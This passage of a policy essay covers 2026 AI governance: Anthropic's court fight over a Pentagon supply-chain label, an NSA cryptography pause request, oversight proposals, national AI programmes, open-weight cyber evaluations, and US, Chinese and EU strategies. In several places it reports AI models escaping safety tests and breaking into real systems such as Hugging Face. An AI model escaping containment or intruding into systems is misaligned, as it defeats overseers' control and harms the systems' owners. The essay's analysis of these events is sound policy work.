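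The Pentagon held that a supplier should not have a veto over military decisions. On 24 February 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but gave the company three days to accept the contract. If it did not, he said, he would label it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using its products, and on 3 March Hegseth formally applied the label.

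The Pentagon also gave a practical reason. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote that Anthropic could alter the model's safeguards and weights. He also doubted that the software would keep working, because an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Anthropic suggested this episode was a misunderstanding. It said it had no back door or "kill switch", and the California court found that the company could enforce its restrictions only through the contract.

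The Pentagon relied on two different laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts, which reached opposite results.

| | District court, California | Appeals court, Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, with a narrower definition of supply chain risk | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Decision | For Anthropic, 27 August | For the Pentagon by two votes to one, 25 September |
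| Main reason | The government had punished criticism and denied the company a fair process | Anthropic could change how Claude works, whatever its motives |

In California, Judge Rita Lin concluded that the government was free to choose another supplier, but that its wider measures against Anthropic were unlawful retaliation for the company's public statements. She noted that Hegseth had considered declaring Anthropic essential to national security days before he called it a threat, and that the Pentagon kept negotiating after the ban and wrote that the two sides were "very close". Government lawyers also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

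The appeals court found no such link. Its majority held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, and that the 2018 law covers anyone able to manipulate a product so that it stops working, even with good intentions. The majority considered the absence of a kill switch irrelevant because Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version and the Pentagon can't use old versions forever.

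Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought Congress meant to cover deliberate, deceptive acts such as sabotage, not a company openly enforcing limits on its product. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, similarly criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words pointed to a different kind of threat.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). The case was still open in November (Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels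 Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026)). For now, the label under the 2018 law stands.

Neither ruling depended on whether Claude was reliable enough for autonomous weapons. The Pentagon can fairly argue that elected leaders and their appointees should decide how an army fights, and a commander needs software that won't stop working during an operation. The Pentagon could have addressed both concerns by buying from another company. The label went further, and Henderson warned that Anthropic's replacement would also have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same treatment.

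Her warning is plausible because the majority's reasoning could apply to any frontier developer. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that one of the judges in the majority called the technology "a fundamental black box" at the hearing in May. All frontier developers also retrain their models. If opacity and retraining are enough to justify a label, the Pentagon can choose which companies to label, and a developer that finds its model unfit for some military task has a reason to keep quiet. Hastings-Woodhouse wants a national project to protect people who raise such concerns, but by Lin's account the government punished a company in this dispute for raising them in public.

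### The request to pause cryptography research

The government's handling of AI research on encryption is a better example of the benefits of state involvement, though much of it remains secret. Encryption relies on mathematical problems that are easy in one direction and very hard to reverse. Multiplying 53 by 61 to get 3,233 is easy, but finding those two factors from the product takes longer. RSA, a widely used encryption system, uses numbers of about 600 digits, which no known method can factor in a useful time on an ordinary computer.

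In a statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not name the affected systems. The weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public, and they do not affect the newer "post-quantum" standards, which rest on different mathematics. The companies had reported the weaknesses to the government and consulted it on what to disclose.

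Two days earlier, *The New York Times* had reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes and protects government systems, had asked the two companies to pause this research. Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, added that the agency wanted to confine any further work to a small team that coordinated closely with it. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, also reported a request to pause, and said it was unclear whether all the companies had complied. He wrote that intelligence officials feared China might steal the work.

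The joint statement did not announce a pause or mention a request. Anthropic and OpenAI said they had restricted access to the findings, would not publish their methods, and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping develop new attacks. They also quoted the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research won't keep adversaries from making similar discoveries. On 8 December the NSA disputed the reports and said it was not slowing AI (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*).

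Stopping research into a security weakness can leave people exposed for longer than doing the research and keeping the details secret. Suppose a hostile state would need 18 months to find a weakness in the encryption that banks and hospitals use, and they would need 12 months to replace it. If American researchers find the weakness now and keep the details secret, the banks and hospitals can finish with six months to spare. If a spy steals the details after three months, the banks and hospitals are exposed for the remaining nine. But if the researchers never look, the replacement doesn't start until the attacks begin, and the banks and hospitals are exposed for the full 12 months.

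A pause is therefore most useful once researchers know enough to warn the public and further work would mainly make an attack easier. VandeHei's account suggests they may have reached that point. The companies had not broken the encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. On 2 December the NSA publicly advised an immediate move to post-quantum encryption, and Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to complete theirs in the first half of 2027, years earlier than previously planned.

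The prompt public warning is some evidence that the NSA did not keep the weakness for its own use, as an agency that breaks codes might be tempted to do. VandeHei considers the NSA the only federal agency with the skills and staff to test the best models thoroughly, and he approves of how it handled the cryptography findings. But he also reports that it examines unreleased models more closely than the public knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. He compares this oversight to "a secret regulatory regime" and finds it unclear why officials keep it hidden. Some secrecy about unrepaired weaknesses is unavoidable, but if decisions about which models to release are also secret, outsiders can't tell whether officials are stopping dangerous models or favouring certain companies.

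### Who should decide, and on what evidence

*When Intelligence Becomes a Strategic Asset* (Richards and Arrington, 2026) argues for independent oversight because governments now see frontier AI as a strategic national asset. Four designs for such oversight, two of them from Anthropic or its chief executive, differ widely in how it could work.

The review under President Trump's June 2026 executive order is voluntary, so a company formally decides whether to take part and how to respond to the findings. But the Commerce Department can threaten export controls on a company that doesn't cooperate. The company can challenge such a control in court, but no court has yet ruled on whether export law permits it. This arrangement is quick and flexible, but companies have to guess what evidence would satisfy officials.

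Rasser would replace it with a security review agency created by Congress. The agency would evaluate claims about dangerous models through the same standard process for every frontier developer, and would have new legal powers for emergencies. It could then choose a remedy in proportion to the danger. Rasser also wants allied countries to eventually recognise one another's reviews, so that a model would not need a separate review in each. Unless Congress provided otherwise, companies could challenge the agency's decisions in court under ordinary administrative law.

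Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico published on 16 October, would give courts a larger role. According to The Next Web, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. This would protect companies well against the kind of order that Anthropic received in June, but officials may struggle to prove that a danger is imminent before it causes harm. The outside evaluators who would supply much of the evidence would not need a licence. Safety advocates called the bill weaker than the main one already before Congress.

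Dario Amodei's own plan, in his November essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, is stricter. It would let the government block risky training as well as risky releases, using evidence from mandatory risk assessments, outside tests and evaluators working inside the labs. Developers would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build its successor. Amodei opposes a general pause.

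David Sacks called this plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes the rules to suit itself. Rules can favour established companies even if they apply equally to everyone. If the required tests cost $20 million a year, a developer with revenue of $10 billion spends 0.2 per cent of its revenue on them, while one with revenue of $100 million spends 20 per cent. An established company might gladly pay for the tests if they keep a newcomer out.

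The charge of capture seems to fit the October bill better than the November plan. The bill would make it hard for the government to stop a model and would override some state laws, although Anthropic said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. The plan would let the government interrupt Anthropic's own training. Rasser answers the general charge by noting that in June officials acted on one company's unvalidated claims about another's product. He considers that a form of capture too, and would rather build an agency with safeguards against it than leave things as they are.

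A right of appeal will mean little unless courts decide appeals quickly. Anthropic's case in the Washington appeals court took 200 days from filing to judgment, even though the court had agreed to speed it up. At that pace, a developer that challenged a 90-day wait would win its case more than three months after the wait had ended. If instead a government had to persuade a court before blocking a model, the model could be in use for half a year before the judges decided.

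## Whether more national AI programmes make the world safer

American courts and agencies can stop an American developer, but people in other countries have no say in those decisions. Many governments have responded by starting their own AI programmes. These may protect a country from being cut off from foreign AI, but countries also share risks, such as cyberattacks, AI-assisted biological weapons and loss of control over AI systems. A virus or malicious program made in one country can harm all the others.

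The effect of a national programme on these risks depends on the work it does. Suppose each programme that trains models near the frontier has a 2 per cent chance a year of losing a dangerous model to thieves or losing control of it. With three such programmes, the chance of at least one failure in a year is about 6 per cent. With ten, it is about 18 per cent. More testing reduces the risk. If one institute has a 30 per cent chance of spotting a dangerous flaw, four institutes working independently have a 76 per cent chance that at least one will spot it. Many national projects neither train models near the frontier nor test them, and only build data centres or adapt an existing model to a local language.

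### Frazier's case against strong sovereignty

Frazier thinks the world will become more dangerous if many countries seek complete control of their AI. He expects governments to have institutions with security clearances develop it. The huge cost of chip factories and data centres also favours state-backed bodies with ties to the armed forces. He argues that these bodies will put weapons and intelligence ahead of medicine and climate science. Other governments will then cooperate less and build up their own AI to defend themselves, making the world as hostile as they feared.

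Since Frazier wrote this in April 2025, few countries have come close to complete control, and most of the projects CNAS tracks have a foreign partner. Frazier expects such partnerships to be temporary, because countries will find dependence on foreigners less tolerable as AI becomes more important. The US order of June 2026 makes that more plausible, although the allies responded mainly by asking for better access to American models.

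The prediction about military priorities fits producer states best. The Pentagon threatened to use emergency powers to get Claude on its own terms, while Singapore has funded models for Southeast Asian languages. Frazier gives no figures for military or civilian spending, so it is hard to tell whether one is crowding out the other.

He also feared that open models would falter as money and talent moved into secret national projects. So far the opposite has happened in China, where companies publish some of the most capable open-weight models even though the government wants self-reliance.

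The arms race requires rivals who seem able to win. A Norwegian language model years behind the frontier gives neither the United States nor China a reason to hurry. Frazier's argument is therefore a serious warning about those two countries and any group of countries rich enough to join the race, but it applies much less to most countries with national AI projects.

One of his remedies is for each government to give a fixed share of its military AI budget, perhaps 5 per cent, to an independent institution that develops AI for public benefit. A government that spends $2 billion a year on military AI would contribute $100 million. That could pay for useful medical research, but it would hardly slow an arms race, because the other $1.9 billion would still go to military AI.

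### Data centres as targets

*AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) maps how such a race could develop. In their model, a country needs chips, electricity, water, data and skilled workers to develop AI. A shortage of any of these leads to investment, which allows growth until the next shortage. Once two countries see each other as rivals, each tries to remove its own shortages and worsen the other's. To worsen its rival's shortages, a country might use missiles, cyberattacks, economic pressure or propaganda that stirs up local opposition to data centres.

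Clancy and Naugle measure a country's AI power mainly by the total computing power it can use, and its sovereignty by the share that comes from its own sources. A country that uses 8 units of computing power, including 2 of its own, has 25 per cent sovereignty. It can reach 50 per cent by building 4 more units, so that it has 6 of its own out of 12, or by giving up 4 rented units, which leaves it with 2 out of 4 and halves its computing power. A government that tracked only the percentage could therefore weaken its country while appearing to succeed.

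On 1 March 2026 Iran targeted two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and debris from a drone damaged another data centre in Bahrain. Iran later threatened to destroy the $30 billion Stargate data centre in the Emirates. Iran's targets in the March attacks belonged to an American company, so the attacks don't show that national programmes make war more likely. A country that hosts foreign AI can also become a target. Computing power is harder to destroy when it is spread over many countries.

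Clancy and Naugle have not yet turned their diagram into a simulation, so the diagram can't show how strong any of these effects are. They also assume that AI leads to strategic competition. The model therefore helps explain how a race might escalate, but it is not evidence that sovereign AI causes one.

### Which risks governments notice

More national programmes could also be dangerous if their governments ignore shared risks. The Stanford and Carnegie researchers met five days after the US order against Anthropic. According to Stanford FSI, people outside the United States worried mainly about Washington's "kill switch" over AI models, although the order had also drawn attention to what the models could do. The researchers had already found that debates about sovereignty focused on dependence, and the order strengthened that focus.

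The researchers also found that many national projects lack clear funding and technical expertise. A ministry that struggles to keep a model running is unlikely to monitor its AI agents closely. OpenAI has far more money and skill than most governments, yet its models escaped from a test in July.

The researchers thought governments might pay more attention to shared risks as dangerous abilities spread. Three months later, leaders and ministers from 21 countries, together with the European Commission, called for mandatory testing of frontier models before release. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* that the group cited recent cases of AI systems escaping safety tests and breaking into real systems. The group also wanted outside experts to have enough access to judge the risks, and governments to share reports of serious incidents.

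Germany, Canada, Australia and Singapore were among the signatories, so concern about catastrophic risk is no longer rare among middle powers. But many of the known signatories are rich, and the Stanford and Carnegie researchers were also describing poorer countries, where lost jobs are a more immediate worry. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign. A government can sign such a call and still fund a national model without safety tests, so its budgets and laws will be better evidence of its priorities than its signature.

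### More governments able to test AI

The best argument for national capacity is that a country with its own experts can test a model's safety itself instead of taking the word of its developer or another government. Britain set up its AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute (AISI), in 2023. In November 2024 the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) brought together bodies from nine countries and the European Commission. The countries included Kenya, Singapore, Japan and the United States, but not China.

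A year later the network dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as its coordinator. According to MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025), AISI said the change reflected a new focus on the network's long-term priorities, especially testing methods. Britain and the United States had already removed the word from the names of their own institutes.

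Better measurement helps safety only if the institutes measure dangerous things and somebody acts on the results. The network's first shared guidance, finished in July 2026, covers how to choose tests, compare results and bring out a model's full abilities. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) also describes papers by individual members. Canada's institute wants evaluators to publish their aims and methods but withhold details that could help someone build a weapon. France's institute advises evaluators with few resources to decide first who will use a result and which findings would change that person's decision.

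Shared methods make it easier to compare a result from Seoul with one from London, but they also make institutes more likely to miss the same flaws. The four institutes in the earlier example had a 76 per cent chance of finding a flaw because they worked independently. If all four used the same tests, their combined chance could be little better than the 30 per cent of a single institute. They need common standards for reporting results, but some of their tests should differ.

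The French advice is difficult for countries that can't order a developer to change its model. At a meeting in Ottawa in June 2026, a policy adviser said that "nothing would happen" if Canada's prime minister called for a pause in AI development (BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails*). A dependent state can still refuse to buy a model, keep it out of hospitals or warn companies to repair their software, but it needs officials with the power to enforce its decisions. Malaysia's digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, warned that AI rules are strong only on paper without an agency to enforce them, according to Digital Watch's *Policymaker’s Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026).

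### When Washington asked developers to keep models from Britain

National testers also depend on the country where the models are developed. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) until the US government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that an official said the aim was to make American systems secure before partners got the models, and gave as the reason, "Because they're American companies". AISI had no legal right to the models, since developers gave it access voluntarily.

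The White House had reversed its request by 11 October, allowing American developers to give Britain early access again, according to a *Telegraph* report summarised in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Bloomberg has described AISI as the best-funded government-backed AI body in the world, so a smaller institute in a less closely allied country could hardly expect better treatment.

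If AISI has to wait for the US government, it can't provide a second opinion before a model is released. American reviewers might miss a flaw that British ones would have found, or officials might overlook a danger because they want an American company to succeed. Independent testing is therefore most valuable when one government decides for everyone whether to release a model, which is also when that government can most easily prevent such testing.

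### Local harms and unreliable suppliers

National programmes may also address harms that a distant developer overlooks. Frazier notes that AI works markedly worse for speakers of Arabic, Thai and Punjabi, and Yoon and colleagues found that one model's safety training had little effect in some languages. Singapore's institute recommends testing the model and also testing the whole system under realistic conditions with representative data. A Thai benefits office could use such tests to discover that its chatbot gives dangerous advice in Thai even though the underlying model does well on English tests.

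The benefits office needs Thai-speaking testers and the authority to withdraw the chatbot, but it doesn't need a Thai frontier model. Woodward and Rogoyski similarly argue that any organisation can practise containment on its own machines without owning a frontier model. Containment means limiting what an AI system can reach.

Having more models to choose from can also help when a supplier fails or is the source of an attack. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face used open-weight models in its defence, according to The Decoder. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, users can also run such models without sending data to the developer and adapt them to particular tasks, and the developer can't later change or withdraw users' copies.

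### What the Kimi K3 assessment measured

A developer can't monitor an open-weight model on someone else's computer or ban the user, and anyone can remove the model's safeguards. This protects a government from its supplier, but it also protects criminals. If the model turns out to be dangerous, nobody can recall the copies.

How much this matters depends on what the models can do. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) provides some of the best evidence. UK AISI and CAISI, the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested Moonshot's model in July, shortly before the company published the weights.

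The table compares K3's results on two tests with those of GLM-5.2, previously the open-weight model most capable of cyberattacks, and the leading American models. ExploitBench gives a model 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from web pages, and measures how far the model gets towards a working attack. The other test simulates a company network of about 20 machines and has 32 steps, which would take an expert around 20 hours. The American average on ExploitBench comes from *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026).

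| Result | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Flaws turned into the most severe kind of attack, out of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Network steps completed, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

K3 was clearly behind the American models on ExploitBench, but its lead over GLM-5.2 is less certain. If each of the 41 tasks were pass or fail, chance could move K3's score of 32 per cent by about 14 points in either direction. GLM-5.2's score falls within that range, and the American average is far outside it. K3's overall cyber rating, which UK AISI and CAISI calculated to compare models over time, is also uncertain because it is based on ExploitBench alone. The other models' ratings draw on more tasks and more kinds of skill.

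K3 also finished the whole network attack in one of ten attempts. With so few attempts, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1 per cent to about 45 per cent. The network was easier to attack than most real ones because it had no defenders, the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, and the designers had built in a way through. The institutes concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone directed it to and gave it initial access.

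The testers switched off the American models' safeguards, which was the right way to judge how close Moonshot is to the frontier. But a criminal who rents an American model gets the version with safeguards. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks, so K3 could be more useful to some criminals than a stronger American model that refuses to help them.

### How long defenders have

AISI measures how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones by finding the earlier closed models they match. In July it estimated a lag of four to seven months in cyber skills, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched the best closed models released four months earlier. On the longer simulated attacks, it matched one released almost seven months earlier, though AISI considers this weaker evidence because it used few such simulations. A full attempt at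 the network attack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with similar closed models.

The lag gives defenders time to use the best closed models to find and fix flaws before attackers can download something similar. According to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks with stronger security. Neither model completed the hardest network AISI tried.

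Mythos 5 is one of the two models that the US government withheld from all foreigners in June. By November, anyone could download a Moonshot model that did about as well on these tests, even though Moonshot had removed security material from the model's training. For this kind of skill, restricting a closed model seems to give defenders about five months. That is enough to repair many programs, but a hospital with old equipment may need much longer.

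These estimates apply only to cyber skills. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's safeguards blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than American models' safeguards did. A few months' warning is also less useful against biological weapons. A software company can release a patch in days, but developing a vaccine and giving it to millions of people takes far longer.

### Downloading a model and publishing one

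A government that downloads an existing open-weight model adds little danger, because attackers can already get the same file. The danger comes mainly from publishing new models that are more capable than those already available. By downloading a model, the government gains a reserve that no supplier can switch off. Woodward and Rogoyski consider such a reserve more capable and more politically exposed than people commonly assume.

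Suppose the best open-weight models are six months behind the frontier and a national laboratory publishes one that is only three months behind. Attackers get its abilities three months sooner, and defenders have half as long to prepare. If the laboratory instead publishes a Swahili model two years behind the frontier, attackers gain almost nothing and Swahili speakers gain a good deal. A government could therefore fund and publish weaker models freely, but require dangerous-capability tests before it publishes one that would lead the open-weight field.

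Keeping a strong national model private would preserve the power to withdraw it. The laboratory would then have to protect the weights from foreign spies and prevent its AI agents from escaping. Every additional laboratory near the frontier would have to succeed at both.

### Trading access for safety commitments

The Stanford and Carnegie researchers discuss a bargain that might give dependent states what they want without creating more frontier developers. The United States would guarantee these states access to its best models, at least for certain important uses. In return, the states would commit to safety and security measures, which might include protecting the models from theft, reporting serious incidents and not publishing dangerous models of their own.

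Frazier proposed something similar in 2025. Under his proposal, countries would share AI technology by default, and a government that wanted to withhold something would have to justify it. Partners that accepted more transparency and inspections would get more advanced technology, and those that kept their promises could get preferential access to chips. He expects such agreements to begin between close allies.

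The researchers give three reasons to doubt that their bargain would work. Many governments don't trust American promises. The United States has more reason to bargain with countries that have something it wants, such as India's data or Brazil's energy, than with countries that don't. And many governments are not worried enough about catastrophic risks to accept restrictions.

Governments that take shared risks seriously need less trust to make a deal. Suppose a country values guaranteed access at 50 and would lose 20 by making the commitments. It should accept if it thinks Washington is more than 40 per cent likely to keep its word. If it also believes that the commitments protect it from harm worth 10, its net loss from them is only 10, and it should accept at anything above 20 per cent. The September call for mandatory testing is encouraging because it suggests concern about shared risks.

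Events since the workshop have given governments little reason to be more trusting. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* that in July the US administration was already dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The administration's later request to withhold models from Britain showed that even a close ally could lose access without breaking any agreement.

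Better open-weight models also make the offer less valuable. If a free model already meets most of a country's needs, guaranteed access might add only 15 in value, and the country would refuse commitments with a burden of 20, however much it trusted Washington. The researchers themselves expect American influence over the spread of AI to decline. A bargain is most likely to attract countries that need the newest models for a few demanding jobs, such as defending a power grid during the months before attackers can download similar models.

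The US government could start smaller by promising to let trusted foreign institutes test new American models before release. The institutes already have the staff and some shared methods, and they would need only temporary access under strict security. They could also easily check whether the promise was kept, because they would know immediately if a model was released without their having been given access.

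## How China, the United States and the European Union combine the goals

China, the United States and the European Union all say they want AI that is capable, safe and under their control, but their official strategies rarely show how they rank these goals. Their laws, budgets and agencies are better evidence. A government that makes safety commitments in exchange for access to American models needs to know which goal the United States would give up first under pressure.

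### China's single programme

Xi Jinping included all three goals in his speech at the Politburo's April 2025 study session on AI, its first on the subject since 2018. According to Xinhua's summary, he wanted China to "win superiority" in AI, to have "autonomously controllable" hardware and software, and to make AI safe. The summary does not rank these goals.

DigiChina's *Xi’s Message to the Politburo on AI* collects specialists' reactions to Xi's speech. Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI noted that Chinese leaders had never before called AI's risks "unprecedented", and that the summary of the speech had a whole paragraph on safety, while such summaries usually have only a sentence or two. Helen Toner of CSET was struck by how little had changed. Xi's reported remarks did not mention language models, agents or AGI. Chinese leaders may therefore have become more worried about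 AI without deciding which dangers worry them most.

The speech follows an official principle called "balancing development and security". The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so the principle can cover a faulty medical system, a cyberattack, dependence on foreign chips or political unrest. The principle doesn't set how much growth to give up for security, so officials are free to decide case by case.

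Ding Xuexiang, a vice premier, explained the principle at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2025. In the official text (Chinese Consulate General in Mumbai, *Ding Xuexiang on Enabling AI and Other Scientific and Technological Innovation*, 2025), he compares AI development to driving on an expressway, where a driver who isn't sure the brakes work will not feel safe pressing the accelerator.

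Ding's comparison with brakes presents safety and capability as complements, which is a good description of some precautions. A reliable shutdown mechanism does not slow an AI system until someone uses it, and it may persuade a cautious company to try the system. But a driver with good brakes must still decide when to slow down. A driver in a race may brake too late, and an AI developer may be less careful than a driver because other people would suffer much of the harm from an accident.

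Ding warned that "disorderly competition" between countries could become an obvious danger that everyone ignores, and promised that China would not engage in "excessive international competition". Three months later, Xi called on China to win superiority in AI.

Self-driving cars test the comparison more literally. In DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), the law professor Angela Huyue Zhang writes that robotaxis operate in more than 20 Chinese cities but only six American ones, though American companies began experimenting years earlier. Chinese regulators set up limited trial zones and gradually worked out rules on liability, insurance and technical standards that helped the cars reach the road. However, Zhang also credits a hierarchical political system that can change laws quickly, and says slower, democratic systems may protect public safety better. The difference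 in the number of cities is therefore not evidence that stricter safety rules speed up adoption.

### What the Five-Year Plan adds

The 15th Five-Year Plan, published in March 2026, sets China's domestic priorities until 2030 and influences budgets and officials' careers. According to *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), an issue of Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China*, the government first wants self-reliance in chips, computing, software and data, and then wants to use AI to raise productivity throughout the economy. The plan also includes a cautious promise to explore "pathways towards AGI development".

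On safety, the government promises to strengthen algorithm registration and security assessments, and to manage risks throughout an AI system's life. It repeats Xi's phrases about monitoring, early warning and emergency response. But the only specific dangers listed in the plan are data abuse, deepfakes and breaches of privacy.

Concordia AI considers general language sensible in a document that has to last five years. A list of specific risks written in March 2026 might well have left out AI agents that break out of their test environments, which became a prominent concern that summer. But agencies can't work out from general language what to prepare for. Officials who have practised responding to a deepfake of a minister may not know what to do about an AI agent that no longer obeys its operators.

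Much of what Chinese officials mean by security is political control. Mei Danowski, a cybersecurity analyst, writes in DigiChina's forum on the plan that the government will continue its campaigns against online material it disapproves of, and that closer oversight of algorithms strengthens the state's control. Wagner and Zhou wrote in 2025 that existing AI rules focused mainly on political content, privacy and bias. A model could satisfy such rules by avoiding banned subjects and still help someone write malware.

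Before the plan appeared, a major Chinese state-affiliated think tank reported that most of the coding models it had evaluated lacked sufficient safeguards against use in cyberattacks, according to AI Safety in China. It also acknowledged that people might lose control of AGI, but gave this risk a medium-to-low priority because it thought the danger unlikely in the near term.

Chinese officials paid more attention to such risks during 2026. In February a state-backed tester added frontier risks to its safety benchmark, and a national standards committee set up a working group on AI safety (AI Safety in China). By September China's AI regulator was warning about loss of control and AI-assisted biological threats, and GLM-5.3's developer had released the model in stages (AI Safety in China).

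Companies' legal duties in China have changed less. According to AI Safety in China, a new clause on AI in the Cybersecurity Law added no requirements. In March, Concordia AI saw no sign that a comprehensive AI law was close. Companies therefore face binding rules on matters such as algorithm registration, but catastrophic risks are covered mostly by standards and guidelines.

The plan also endorses what Zhang calls "trigger-based regulation" for new industries, in which officials let companies experiment and step in once a concrete risk appears. This can work for a fraudulent app, which a regulator can remove, but it works badly for an open-weight model because nobody can recall the copies already downloaded.

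### Safety as a burden and as part of winning

In its early statements, the US government made no comparable claim that safety and speed go together. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance told world leaders that building power plants and chip factories would win the AI future (The Washington Times, 2025) and that "hand-wringing about safety" would not (Vance, *JD Vance’s full speech on AI and the EU*). He also warned against excessive regulation and said he had come to talk about AI opportunity instead of AI safety (Nover, 2025, *JD Vance preaches innovation above all*).

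Vance said in the speech that not all safety concerns should "go out the window" (The Daily Signal's *Vance Outlines Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda*, 2025). He also promised to stop hostile foreign governments from using AI for surveillance, propaganda and military advantage, and to "safeguard American AI" (Grabien's *VP Vance at the AI Action Summit in Paris*). He treated safety rules that regulators imposed on companies as a burden, but saw protecting the United States from its rivals as part of winning.

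The administration's main AI strategy, *America's AI Action Plan* (White House, July 2025), shows the same division. In it, President Trump calls "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" a national security imperative. The strategy has three parts: accelerating innovation, building infrastructure, and leading in international diplomacy and security. It relies heavily on removing regulations that might slow companies down.

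The US plan nevertheless gives priority to evaluating models, assessing national security risks, preventing biological threats and studying how models work internally, according to a summary in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan*. A government that wants to win the AI race has its own reasons to fund this work. An army can't rely on a system whose failures it can't predict, and testers who understand American models can also evaluate Chinese ones.

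The table compares these positions with what the government did in 2026.

| Kind of safety | Position in 2025 | Action in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on how companies develop AI | A burden | An accord with no penalties |
| Testing and understanding models | Part of winning | A voluntary review before release, with the threat of export controls |
| Keeping AI from hostile states | Part of winning | The June order against Anthropic and the November rule on chips |

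The largest change was in what officials feared. Vance had warned about foreign governments misusing AI, but in June 2026 the administration treated an American company's product as a security threat. Its methods changed less. It used export law, private pressure and voluntary agreements, and still avoided rules requiring every developer to take the same precautions.

Emergency powers let officials act within hours, as they did in June, but officials usually use them after someone has reported a particular danger. A general rule could require tests before anyone knows what a model can do. The voluntary review partly makes up for the lack of such a rule.

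The American and Chinese plans have more in common than Vance's and Ding's speeches suggest. Martin Chorzempa, an economist, writes in DigiChina's forum that both governments treat AI as a strategic competition, want to speed up its development and spread, and favour open models despite the safety risks. The Chinese plan even contains the military phrase "storm heavily fortified positions". Chorzempa thinks the main difference is the role of the state. Washington mostly tries to remove obstacles for companies, while Beijing organises the supply of chips, computing power and data.

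### Regulation as European sovereignty

The European Union has no developer as strong as the leading American ones, so it exercises control mainly through rules. After President Trump threatened to retaliate against EU laws that fine American technology companies, European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen replied in September 2025, "we set our own standards, we set our own regulations" (Washington Examiner, *EU defends tech rules as Trump threatens retaliation*).

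These rules influence companies abroad because the European market is large. The AI Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it is based (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). An American developer that earned €4 billion a year in Europe would probably comply if doing so cost €100 million. If compliance cost more than it earned there, it would do better to leave, and European users would lose the model.

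Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act against developers of the most advanced models. According to the Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, its AI Office can demand information, examine a model, require the developer to reduce risks, and restrict or recall the model. It can also fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, which would be €900 million for a company with sales of €30 billion.

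The office prefers to begin with what it calls technical compliance dialogues, and to use these powers only if the dialogues are not enough. It may also be understaffed. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the policy organisation Pour Demain, which judged the office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

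Critics such as Vance argue that Europe's caution holds back its own AI industry. Enforcement of the Act against advanced models can't have caused Europe's weakness, because it began only in August 2026, when American companies already had a long lead. Companies may have invested less in Europe because they expected strict rules, but they also had other reasons to build elsewhere. *EU Tech Sovereignty Package* (Blancato, 2026) notes, for example, that energy costs more in the EU than in the United States or China.

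### The planned investigations

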